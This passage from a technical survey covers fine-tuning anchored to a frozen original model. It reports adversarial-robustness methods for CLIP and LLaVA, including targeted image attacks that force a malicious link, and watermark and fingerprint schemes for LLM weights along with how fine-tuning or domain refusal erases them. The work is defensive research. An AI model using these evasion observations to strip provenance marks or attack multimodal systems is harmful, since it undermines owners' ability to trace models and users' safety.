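| Outputs, ordinary distance | 48.21 | 27.23 |
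| Internal features, ordinary distance | 38.32 | 22.90 |
| Internal features, cosine distance | 52.98 | 24.53 |

Matching features by ordinary distance gave worse results than TeCoA with no matching. This is probably because the frozen model's features were computed on attacked images, so the closer the modified model gets to them, the more of the attack's distortion it copies. The distances also have different scales, so the same weight can enforce matching much more strongly with one distance than with another.

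PMG-AFT took 849 seconds for each pass through the training images, 54% more than TeCoA's 551. The frozen model accounts for only part of the increase, because the consistency term also requires running the modified model on the clean images.

### FARE

Schlarmann and colleagues chose a different target in their method, FARE. The modified model sees the attacked image, and its embedding has to match the frozen model's embedding of the *clean* one. With φ for CLIP's image network, the loss is

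$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\theta; x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

This term serves as both the property loss and the matching loss, because the allowed changes include no change at all, so the maximum is at least as large as the drift on the clean image. If training brings the loss down to r², the clean embedding and every attacked one are within r of the original. FARE needs no labels, category phrases or text network, so a developer could train it on any collection of images.

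To show that this protects CLIP's answers, Schlarmann and colleagues proved a bound on how far the similarity between an image and a phrase t can move. Write a for the original embedding of the image, b for the new one and ψ(t) for the embedding of the phrase. Then

$$\big|\cos(b, \psi(t)) - \cos(a, \psi(t))\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|a\|}, \frac{2}{\|b\|}\right)\|a-b\|.$$

The proof starts by dividing both embeddings by the length of a, which leaves them ‖a − b‖/‖a‖ apart. Rescaling b to length one then moves it by at most the same distance, because the lengths of a and b differ by at most ‖a − b‖. The similarity to a phrase embedding of length one therefore changes by at most the total, 2‖a − b‖/‖a‖. Swapping a and b gives the other term in the minimum, with ‖b‖ in the denominator.

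If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its similarity to any possible phrase changes by at most 0.1. But if the best phrase leads the next by only 0.05, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only when the embedding moves by less than 0.125, about 1% of its length. Real drift is often too large for the theorem to guarantee individual answers.

Matching raw embeddings also lets a developer replace CLIP inside a larger system. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about images by feeding CLIP's embeddings into a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues swapped in robust versions of CLIP and left the rest of LLaVA unchanged. Each score below is an average over two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. The scores are not percentages, because the captioning measure can exceed 100.

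| Image network | Training radius | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

At each radius, FARE scored higher than TeCoA in every column. Even the FARE model trained at 4/255 kept more of LLaVA's ordinary ability than the TeCoA model trained at 2/255, and it was more robust. FARE's loss has no λ, so the training radius controls the trade-off. Doubling the radius lowered FARE's score on clean images by 6.1 points and raised its score under the larger attack by 6.2.

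Schlarmann and colleagues also tested *targeted* attacks, which try to make LLaVA produce an exact text such as a link to a malicious website. They ran 150 attempts at each radius, with 10,000 search steps per attempt. Every attempt succeeded against the original CLIP, but none succeeded against the FARE or TeCoA models trained at 4/255, even at the larger radius. FARE still affected ordinary use. In a test of whether LLaVA reports objects that are not in the picture, its score fell from 84.5 with the original CLIP to 80.8 with the FARE model trained at 2/255, and to 75.9 with TeCoA.

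### A separate limit on clean drift

FARE controls clean drift only through the attacked images, which becomes a problem at large radii. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found in *LORE* that clean accuracy fell sharply and unstably early in FARE training at 8/255 and 10/255. They also tried adding λ times the squared drift on clean images, as in the two-part objective described at the start, but across a range of λ values, each gain in robustness still greatly reduced clean accuracy.

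LORE instead limits how far each image's clean embedding may drift from the original. The squared distance between the two may be at most ρ times the squared length of the original. A small extra network chooses the penalty weight λ for each image from its original embedding, and training raises λ where the drift exceeds the limit. LORE gave higher robust accuracy than the fixed penalty at similar clean accuracy, which suggests that using a single λ for all images can be part of the problem.

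The limit also implies, by the FARE theorem, that similarities to phrases change by at most 2√ρ. At ρ = 0.1, one of the values used, the bound is 0.63. This is far too loose to guarantee any answer, so the evidence for LORE is its measured accuracy.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that a model's robustness is limited when its embeddings must stay close to those of CLIP. They built versions of LLaVA around image networks that other researchers had trained on attacked images and captions from the web, with no requirement to match CLIP. With a network the same size as FARE's, the average captioning score was 41.6 under a strong attack at 8/255, compared with 13.0 for FARE, and 96.1 on clean images, compared with 87.6.

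These networks had far more adversarial training than FARE's two passes through ImageNet, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from the matching requirement. They also need a language model trained to use their embeddings. FARE works in an existing system without changes to the rest of it, and its fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

### The 2026 comparison

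In April 2026, Xing and colleagues published a comparison of CLIP, FARE and their own method, AdvFLYP, on 14 image collections. The first figures for CLIP in this account come from that comparison. Robust accuracy is the average over three kinds of attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 1/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 2.35 | 0.34 |
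| FARE | 59.45 | 22.08 | 4.74 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.00 | 17.71 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 34.87 | 18.31 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 25.41 | 6.47 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 35.61 | 20.07 |
| AdvFLYP with matching | 55.84 | 38.39 | 21.69 |

TGA-ZSR uses the text of the correct label to guide the model's attention to parts of the image. It lost almost all its robustness under one of the three attacks, so its average across the three is misleading.

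FARE's clean accuracy was only 2.6 points below CLIP's, but it was less robust than the other methods at 1/255. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern after training on TinyImageNet. FARE had the highest clean accuracy in their test, at 58.68%, but its robust accuracy was 17.88%, compared with 26.00% for TeCoA.

This does not mean that FARE has the worse trade-off. Xing and colleagues describe training with a two-step search at a radius of 1/255, which is small enough that FARE can remain close to the original model. Schlarmann and colleagues used a ten-step search, larger radii and a larger CLIP model. On 13 collections, their FARE model trained at 4/255 had a clean accuracy of 61.1% and a robust accuracy of 45.9% against attacks at 2/255. TeCoA trained at 2/255 had lower accuracy on both measures, at 60.0% and 43.6%. A fair comparison would require training each method at several radii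 and plotting its clean accuracy against its robust accuracy. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one copy of CLIP with a loss like TeCoA's and another with a loss like FARE's, then uses both to train a third.

AdvFLYP had the best robust accuracy in the table. It continues CLIP's original training, but with attacked images. Xing and colleagues collected a million captioned images from the web. They trained the image network to match each attacked image to its own caption among the 256 in the batch. The attack alters all 256 images together to make these matches as bad as possible. As with TeCoA, the text network stays frozen. Training it as well lowered clean accuracy by about two points and robust accuracy by about four.

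AdvFLYP's average also hides poor results on some types of images. On satellite images, AdvFLYP without matching had a robust accuracy of 5.24%, compared with 14.10% for TeCoA. Adding the matching terms raised it to 12.27%. No method reached 7% robust accuracy at identifying aircraft models.

### When matching features helps

The matching version of AdvFLYP adds two losses, one comparing output probabilities, as PMG-AFT does, and the other comparing embeddings, which had done badly in tests by Wang and colleagues. Each loss penalizes the modified model when its result on an attacked image differs from the frozen model's result on the same attacked image or from its own result on the clean image. Xing and colleagues added these losses to AdvFLYP and to TeCoA, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 1/255.

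| Added losses | AdvFLYP clean (%) | AdvFLYP robust (%) | TeCoA clean (%) | TeCoA robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27 | 34.94 | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| Outputs | 53.86 | 37.40 | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| Embeddings | 57.50 | 35.01 | 52.31 | 32.94 |
| Both | 55.84 | 37.74 | 54.22 | 33.88 |

In AdvFLYP, matching embeddings added 3.2 points of clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, while matching outputs mainly improved robustness. In TeCoA, matching outputs improved both measures, and matching embeddings added little.

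Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to the images used in training. Web captions are often inaccurate, and an attack that drives an image away from its caption can distort the embedding badly. Training on such embeddings may damage the image network, so a penalty on large shifts protects it. TeCoA's attack only has to push an image towards another ImageNet category, which may distort its embedding less.

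Their measurements support part of this explanation. An attack turned the original CLIP's embeddings by an average of 0.59 radians, or about 34 degrees, compared with 6.8 degrees for AdvFLYP and 5.6 degrees for the version with both matching losses. The losses therefore reduce distortion, but Xing and colleagues did not report the same angle for TeCoA, so they have not shown that its attacks distort embeddings less.

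The details of the loss also matter. Matching embeddings slightly improved TeCoA in this test, but ordinary feature distance made it much worse in the earlier one. Xing and colleagues scale every embedding to length one before comparing them, and they add a second comparison with the clean image. Both changes could make matching a distorted reference less harmful. In a smaller run, keeping only the comparisons with the frozen model and removing those with the modified model's own clean results made performance worse, especially on clean images.

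### What the web data changed

Some of the damage from TeCoA and PMG-AFT comes from training on ImageNet, not from the attacks. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.75% to 67.19%, while its average on the other 14 collections fell from 62.03% to 60.46%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of captioned web data left that average almost unchanged, at 62.14%. This fits the earlier evidence on clean data, since the web images resemble CLIP's original training data.

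They also separated the effect of the images from that of the text. They had a vision-language model describe each ImageNet photograph, then trained on those descriptions with AdvFLYP's losses. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training data | 14 other collections (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with category labels (PMG-AFT) | 33.89 | 37.17 |
| ImageNet with written descriptions | 36.93 | 34.34 |
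| Web images with captions (AdvFLYP with matching) | 37.74 | 29.47 |

The richer text seems to matter most for the gain on the other collections. About 3.0 of the 3.9 points came without any web images. The contrastive loss alone does not explain the gain, because when Xing and colleagues used it with plain category labels, robust accuracy was 31.23%, slightly below TeCoA's 32.17%. With only category labels, training moves every photograph of a dog towards the same phrase and does little to preserve the differences between them.

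Using web images instead of described ImageNet photographs raised robust accuracy on car models from 19.28% to 24.61%, but lowered it on pets from 64.95% to 59.88%. Both clean and robust accuracy improved steadily with more web data, so using more than a million pairs may improve them further.

However, FARE keeps its advantage on clean images when trained on web data. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained several methods on the same captioned web images, and FARE had higher clean accuracy than AdvFLYP on most of the collections tested.

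### Recognising places within a fixed budget

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, November 2026) applied FARE's idea to place-recognition models, which help a robot or vehicle work out where it is by finding the most similar photograph in a database with known locations. *Top-1 recall* is the share of camera images for which the most similar photograph shows the right place. Attacks at 1/255 reduced it to at most 0.2% for two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, on all four test collections.

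Their training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_{\text{rank}}\, L_{\text{rank}}(x') + \lambda_{\text{anchor}}\,\big\|f_\theta(x') - f_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The first part repeats the model's original training loss on clean images. The second, the rank loss, requires an attacked image to be closer to a photograph of the right place than to similar photographs of other places. The third, the *anchor*, is FARE's loss, with the frozen model again given only the clean image. The rank loss alone would allow any rearrangement of the embeddings that puts the right place first, including one that makes other searches worse. The anchor rules out most of these rearrangements.

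Before running any experiments, Kira and colleagues decided to accept a loss of at most five points of clean recall. During training, they regularly used 2,000 validation images to measure clean recall and a robust score, which is the average recall under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. They selected the checkpoint with the highest robust score within the five-point limit.

Adversarial training without the anchor never produced a usable checkpoint. On SuperVLAD, it had already lost 9.5 points of clean score by its first check, while the anchored version had lost 2.2. The anchored version later reached a robust score of 47.3 on SuperVLAD with a clean loss of 4.6 points, and 55.3 on BoQ with a clean loss of 4.7 points and no new tuning. Training without the anchor eventually reached higher robust scores, peaking at 56.1 on SuperVLAD and 58.3 on BoQ, but it passed the anchored version only after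 losing 14.3 and 13.0 clean points, respectively.

A series of shorter runs on SuperVLAD shows how much the weight of the anchor matters:

| Anchor weight | Best robust score within the budget | Clean loss of that checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | over budget |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 35.4 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 30.7 | 3.4 |

Raising the anchor's weight from 0.1 to 1 greatly increased the robustness the model could reach within the budget, probably because a weakly anchored model exceeds the budget before it learns to resist attacks. At a weight of 10, the anchor starts to limit robustness, as expected from the simple two-direction example.

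On new places, the loss of clean recall exceeded the budget. SuperVLAD's average on the four test collections fell from 84.2% to 71.9%, more than twice the permitted loss. Recall fell by only 1.6 points on Pitts30k, a set of city street views, but by 17.0 on Nordland, which shows one railway route in different seasons, and by 21.1 on SPED, which also has large changes in season and lighting. Fine-tuning without attacks lowered recall on Nordland by 6.5 points, so the choice of training images accounts for part of the loss.

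Without the budget, plain adversarial training was about as robust as the anchored version at 2/255, but its clean recall was about ten points lower. At 4/255 it was more robust, by 9.2 points on SuperVLAD and 5.6 on BoQ, so a developer who expects strong attacks might accept the larger clean loss. To reduce the losses in unfamiliar places, Kira and colleagues suggest applying the anchor to unlabelled images from wherever the system will operate, but they have not yet tested this.

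## Adding a watermark or fingerprint to a model's weights

Adding a watermark, unlike adding robustness, always requires changing the original model's outputs on ordinary inputs to some extent. But the owner can choose where the outputs change, and that choice largely determines whether the original model is a good reference.

### The red-green watermark

Researchers call the common design described earlier, which makes a secret set of tokens more likely, the *red-green watermark*. Before each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous k tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary, apparently at random, into green and red tokens. A fraction γ of the vocabulary is green. The program adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities as usual. If the green tokens had a total probability of g before the boost, they now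 have

$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta} + 1 - g}.$$

With g = 0.25, a boost of δ = 4 raises the green share from 25% to about 95%, while δ = 0.5 raises it only to 35%. A strong boost does the most harm where the next token is almost certain. Suppose "York" has a probability of 0.999 after "New" but is red, and all the other plausible tokens are green. A boost of 4 raises the chance of a wrong word from one in a thousand to about one in nineteen.

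To test a text, the key holder recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. In n tokens written without the key, about γn should be green, by luck alone. The test statistic measures how far the actual count G exceeds this, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text with γ = 0.25, about 50 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 80 gives z = 4.9, which happens by chance in fewer than one in a million texts. The same token after the same context always has the same colour, so repeated phrases would distort the count. The detector therefore counts each combination of context and token only once.

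### Distilling the watermark into the weights

A published model has to carry the watermark in its weights. *Watermark distillation*, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model to produce the boosted probabilities unaided. A frozen copy of the original computes its probabilities for each position in a training text, the program boosts the green tokens, and the modified model learns to match the result:

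$$L_{\text{watermark}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{RedGreen}(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\ \text{key})\ \big\|\ p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

This is the matching loss with a shifted target, so training stops pushing once the model has learned the watermark.

The model has to memorise the lists because a token's meaning doesn't determine its colour. If the lists depend only on the previous token, a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 128,000 lists to learn. If they depend on the previous four, there are more than 10²⁰ possible contexts. *MarkTune* therefore used one previous token when it tested distillation, although its ordinary red-green watermark used four.

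The training target can also boost fewer tokens than the standard watermark does. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* boosts green tokens only among the original model's most probable choices, which improved the distilled model's performance. In the "New York" example, most of the wrong words would get no boost.

### A fingerprint that appears only in French

An owner who only wants to recognise a stolen model doesn't need to mark all its text. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) trains models to watermark their answers to French prompts and to answer everything else as before. The owner can then send French prompts to a suspicious online service and test the replies for the watermark.

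1. The owner makes a frozen copy of the original model.
2. At each step, the training program draws a batch of French text and a batch of general text. Half of the general text consists of instructions with answers, and half comes from web pages.
3. For the French batch, the frozen model's probabilities, with the green tokens boosted, serve as the target. This gives the watermark loss above.
4. For the general batch, the frozen model's unaltered probabilities serve as the target. This gives the matching loss.
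5. The program adds λ times the matching loss to the watermark loss and updates the modified model.

The frozen model therefore supplies both targets. For the matching loss, Gloaguen and colleagues did not use KL divergence but a one-sided penalty that counts only the probabilities that have risen:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_t \sum_v \max\big(p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t}) - p_{\theta_0}(v\mid x_{<t}),\ 0\big).$$

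The penalty sums only the increases in token probability, because a red-green watermark distorts text by making unlikely tokens more probable. But probabilities add up to one, so the total increase equals the total decrease, and the penalty is the total variation distance.

The one-sided penalty and KL divergence have different gradients. Suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the modified model has drifted to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The gradient of the KL divergence is (−0.01, +0.01, 0), while that of the one-sided penalty is about (−0.14, +0.17, −0.02). The penalty's gradient hardly shrinks as the drift gets smaller, so it resists even slight changes, but it can also make the model jitter around the reference's probabilities instead of settling on them.

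Gloaguen and colleagues trained three chat models with γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, using about 82 million tokens and $6 of computing per model. They scored each model on eight benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rate the quality of the model's French answers from 0 to 10.

| Model | Average of eight benchmarks | Coding | French benchmark | Rated quality of French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 5.10 |
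| Llama 3.2 1B, fingerprinted | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 3.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 6.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, fingerprinted | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 5.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 6.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fingerprinted | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 4.82 |

The averages barely changed despite two losses. The smallest model's coding score fell from 0.37 to 0.31, but its average stayed at 0.42 because of small gains elsewhere and rounding. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the drop to small models being fragile under any fine-tuning. The clean data may also have contributed, since general instructions and web pages contain little code.

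The larger loss is in the quality of the French, where ratings fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points. The French benchmark fell by at most 0.03, but a model can know the right answer and still write it badly. In its advice on a leaking tap, for example, the fingerprinted 1B model wrote "un little tube PVC". Boosting unlikely tokens would produce mistakes like this English word in a French sentence, though the original model's answer to the same question also had faults. Outside French, ratings changed by less than 0.3.

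A weaker watermark would reduce this damage. On the 3B model, the French benchmark score was 0.61 with δ = 0.5 and 0.57 with the strongest setting. At every strength tested, 1,000 questions were enough to detect the fingerprint. Gloaguen and colleagues kept δ = 4 because they considered the loss of quality small and confined to French, and they prioritized easy detection. An owner with many French-speaking customers might reasonably choose a lower value or a different domain. Medical text worked as well as French in their tests. A watermark on mathematics took more questions to detect, because there is often only one sensible next token, and it lowered the 3B model's score on school mathematics problems from 0.61 to 0.56.

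### How much the matching loss contributed

Removing the matching loss had only a small effect in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, although they describe the loss as critical. When they trained the 3B model without it, the average benchmark score was 0.57 instead of 0.58, and the French score did not change. They ran this comparison only on the 3B model, which had lost the least performance to begin with. The 1B model would have been a better test because its coding score was weaker.

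They also checked whether a watermark trained on mathematics appeared in answers on other subjects. It did not show up in 1,000 answers on each of code, medicine and general topics, even though they had trained this model without the matching loss as well.

The likely explanation is that the watermark loss already keeps the model close to the original. Its target is the frozen model's own output with one systematic change, so it puts little pressure on the model to change in other ways. This fits the earlier evidence from *RL's Razor* that training toward the nearest acceptable output causes less forgetting. The separate matching loss should matter more when the property loss has a target further from the model's normal output, such as a fixed reply to a secret question.

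### Thousands of secret questions

Most fingerprints for language models are fixed replies to secret questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) wanted to put thousands of these fingerprints into one model, because each question becomes useless once an owner has revealed it to prove a theft. They preserved the model's usefulness in two ways that don't require matching the frozen model's probabilities.

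After each training step, they move the weights part of the way back to the original:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0,$$

with λ = 0.75. This acts as a penalty on the squared change in the weights. They also make a quarter of the training data ordinary text sampled from the original model, a noisier substitute for matching its probabilities.

The choice of replies made a larger difference than either safeguard. Earlier methods used a random token as the reply, but training a model to answer a sensible question with a random word requires changing the model a lot. Nasery and colleagues instead sort the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones that together hold 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three. The resulting replies are plausible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% under the original model. They put 1,024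 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B and measured its average score on a set of general benchmarks. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions and counted how many fingerprints survived.

| Secret replies | Averaging and sampled text | Benchmark score | Fingerprints surviving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| Random | yes | 55.8 | 8.9 |
| Plausible but uncommon | no | 58.0 | 97.1 |
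| Plausible but uncommon | yes | 61.1 | 77.0 |

Fingerprints with plausible replies and no safeguards preserved more utility and survived further training better than fingerprints with random replies and both safeguards. Adding both safeguards to the plausible replies raised utility by another 3.1 points but reduced the number of surviving fingerprints by a fifth. A model held close to the original learns each reply by a narrower margin, so less further training can erase it. With this design, Nasery and colleagues could add up to 24,576 fingerprints without a large loss of utility.

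Gloaguen and colleagues got much worse results from the same kind of fingerprint, which failed after 17 of 18 fine-tuning runs, while their French fingerprint survived all 18. The comparison is not quite fair to the older method. Nasery and colleagues mostly used one-token replies. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted the method to chat models and trained it on long replies, where a single changed word counts as a miss, and they required at least 401 of 1,024 replies to match exactly.

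An advantage of the French fingerprint is that evidence accumulates across replies. A thousand replies of up to 200 tokens might contain 100,000 distinct combinations of token and context. In a sample that large, a green share of 25.4% instead of 25% is enough to detect the watermark with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. That much can remain even after fine-tuning removes most of the watermark. The test costs the owner about 20 cents in model fees. The fingerprint's main weakness is that a thief who learns which domain carries it can refuse all questions in that domain, though refusing all French would also drive away customers.

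### Writing the mark directly into the weights

A fingerprint helps an owner who can query a running model. Finding out whether a model wrote a particular news article requires a mark in all the text the model generates. Two methods add this mark by editing the weights, without fine-tuning the language model.

GaussMark, by Block and colleagues, adds random noise to one of the model's weight matrices. The noise ξ is the secret key, and each of its d entries comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To test a text y, the owner runs it through the *original* model and computes the gradient g of its log-probability with respect to that matrix. The gradient shows how to change the weights to make the text more likely. If the text came from the model with the added noise, g should point partly in the direction of ξ. The statistic measures the alignment between them:

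$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi, g\rangle}{\sigma\,\|g\|}.$$

If the writer did not use the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly for any text, because projecting this noise onto any fixed direction gives a normal variable. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false alarm rate of 1%.

The noise also changes the model's outputs, and *MarkTune* proves a bound on how much. The KL divergence from the original is zero when nothing has changed, and so is its slope. If M is the largest curvature, a change of Δ in the weights can raise the divergence to at most M‖Δ‖²/2. The noise has an expected squared length of σ²d, so

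$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0+\xi}\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \sigma^2 d.$$

Doubling the noise quadruples this bound. A larger σ or d also makes the watermark easier to detect, so the owner cannot strengthen the signal without allowing more drift. Getting a usable signal from Qwen3-4B required noise about as large as the matrix itself.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead edits the output layer, the matrix U that turns the final hidden state h into token scores. It replaces U with U + ΔW, which adds ΔWh to the scores. ΔW is the product of three matrices. One maps hidden states so that passages with similar meanings end up close together, the next uses this position to weight a limited number of green lists, and the last contains the lists. A paraphrase tends to select the same lists as the original sentence, so the watermark survives rewording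 better. The detector caught at least 99% of marked texts with a 1% false alarm rate.

OpenStamp's detector compares a text's probability under the marked model with its probability under the original. The owner has to keep the original weights secret, because subtracting them from the published ones would reveal ΔW. The method therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public.

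### MarkTune's case against the original as reference

MarkTune starts with weaker noise than GaussMark uses, then strengthens the signal with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight continuations of each prompt, and the reward for each is its value of ψ. A second term, weighted by λ, protects quality. This term would usually be a KL penalty toward the original model, but *MarkTune* argues that a KL penalty is the wrong choice for a watermark.

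The main argument is that a stronger signal necessarily moves the model away from the original, so increasing the reward also increases the penalty. The original is also an imperfect model of good text, and a model can write well without staying close to it. KL divergence is stricter than a reader would be, because it counts changes in wording that nobody would notice. Large networks probably have many weight settings that produce measurably different output but equally good text.

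A simplified model makes the conflict precise. Suppose only the last layer of the network can change. The distribution that best balances a reward r against a KL penalty toward a reference q is

$$\pi(y) \propto q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

If the reward is GaussMark's alignment before it is divided by the gradient's length, this is the reference model with ξ/λ added to its weights. If the reference is the original model, the result is GaussMark with a different amount of noise. Reinforcement learning then couldn't improve on GaussMark, because adding noise already gives the best tradeoff between signal and divergence from the original. Any improvement has to come from measuring quality differently.

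MarkTune therefore uses either human text or a stronger model as an outside reference. With human text, the second term is ordinary next-token training on web pages, and with a stronger model, it is a KL penalty toward that model. An appendix compares both choices with using the original model as the reference. All runs use Qwen3-4B, 200-token texts and a 1% false alarm rate. A larger Qwen model is used to compute perplexity, and lower is better.

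| Method | Texts detected (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1.0 | 4.92 |
| Distilled red-green watermark | 76.2 | 5.54 |
| GaussMark | 78.8 | 5.16 |
| MarkTune, no quality term | 99.2 | 5.88 |
| MarkTune, original model, checkpoint with similar quality | 79.6 | 5.09 |
| MarkTune, original model, checkpoint with similar detection | 94.0 | 5.46 |
| MarkTune, stronger model, λ = 0.01 | 85.4 | 5.13 |
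| MarkTune, stronger model, λ = 0.005 | 93.0 | 5.36 |
| MarkTune, human text, λ = 0.01 | 96.4 | 5.04 |

With the original model as reference, MarkTune did about as well as plain GaussMark, as the simplified model predicts. With human text instead, its detection rate was 17 points higher at about the same perplexity, far too large a difference to be noise.

However, the stronger model was only slightly better as a reference than the original: at 93% to 94% detection, perplexity was 5.36 with the stronger model and 5.46 with the original. Even that difference may be biased, because the larger Qwen model used to measure perplexity was also the stronger reference. So moving the reference away from the original is probably not the whole explanation. The human-text run also used a different loss. Next-token training corresponds to forward KL divergence, while both runs with a reference model used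 reverse KL. The test with the original model also used only the settings from the human-text run, including λ.

The human text was also not a better target in general. Training the unmarked model on it for the same number of steps raised its perplexity from 4.92 to 4.97. *MarkTune* accepts that an outside reference need not be better than the original model on every task. Training on the human text seems to penalise bad writing without penalising every departure from the original model's usual output.

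This gain matters only if the owner cares about good text in general. A company whose customers rely on the model's existing answers may want the same answers after watermarking, and perplexity does not measure whether they have changed. Marek and colleagues found that next-token training on outside text can also damage a model's knowledge, but MarkTune's loss on MMLU was negligible. On mathematics and coding tests, MarkTune ranked first or second among the three methods that put the watermark in the weights.

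### One domain or all text

MarkTune's argument applies when the watermark and the matching loss act on the same text. For a detector like OpenStamp's, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027) note in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* that the average evidence per token in marked text equals the KL divergence from the marked model to the original, so reducing the divergence reduces the evidence by the same amount. In their setup, a detection threshold of about 4.6 nats of total evidence is enough to keep false alarms on the original model's text below 1%. A 64-token text reaches that threshold on average only if the models differ by at least 0.072 nats per token. If a matching loss held the difference to 0.01 nats per token, the average evidence would be 0.64 nats, and most marked texts would escape detection. The general limit on detection without distortion implies much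 the same for other detectors.

The French fingerprint avoids this conflict because its matching loss covers only text that should carry no mark, so it does not penalise the drift that makes the fingerprint detectable. The model can match the original perfectly in English without weakening the signal in French. The two losses can still interfere during training because they share the same weights. The original is the natural reference here, since a stronger model or human text would only introduce unwanted changes.

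Watermark distillation can use the original model as a reference even though it marks all text, because the program first adds the watermark to the original's outputs. The watermark and the reference conflict only when a separate penalty pulls the model toward the *unmarked* original. Distillation also fixes the amount of distortion in advance, through δ, whereas MarkTune can search for a less damaging way to produce the same signal. In the table above, this gave MarkTune much better detection at lower perplexity, although it took about eight hours on four high-end graphics processors.

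An owner can also watermark only some of a model's text. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small model to watermark only the passages between two marker tokens and to match the original model everywhere else. They suggest using this in reasoning models to watermark only the reasoning or only the final answer. In another test, they watermarked only harmful text. The detector flagged half of the harmful answers at a 1% false alarm rate, and fewer than 1% of ordinary answers.

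A third option, for image generators, is to choose a distance measure unaffected by the watermark. Stable Signature (Fernandez et al., 2023) fine-tunes the decoder that turns a generator's internal numbers into a picture. One loss trains the decoder to hide a fixed string of bits that a separate network can read back. The other penalizes visible differences between each picture and the one the original decoder makes from the same numbers. Every picture carries the mark, so the decoder cannot match the original pixel for pixel, but it can hide the bits in changes that people hardly see. Text has no equally good measure of which changes a reader would notice, and MarkTune's use of human writing is a rough substitute.

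### What survives later changes

Once an owner publishes a model, other people will fine-tune it, compress it and merge it with other models, usually without intending to remove a watermark. By 2026, watermarks in the weights did little harm to utility, but most did not survive such changes. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* tested distilled red-green watermarks in Llama 3.1 8B that kept benchmark scores within about two points of the original model's. Before any changes, the watermarks were detectable in about 98% of texts. After ordinary fine-tuning on German or mathematics, detection fell to 15–25% on text in the fine-tuning domain and 28–40% on other text.

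OpenStamp survives compression much better than fine-tuning. Shekhar and colleagues tested two marked models with 7 billion parameters each. They still detected 86% to 95% of texts after storing the weights at lower precision or deleting 30% of the weights. After 500 steps of light fine-tuning on web text, detection fell to 28.8% for one model and 11.6% for the other. OpenStamp is therefore still easy to remove by fine-tuning, though it may be harder to remove this way than earlier methods, as Bakshi and colleagues had claimed.

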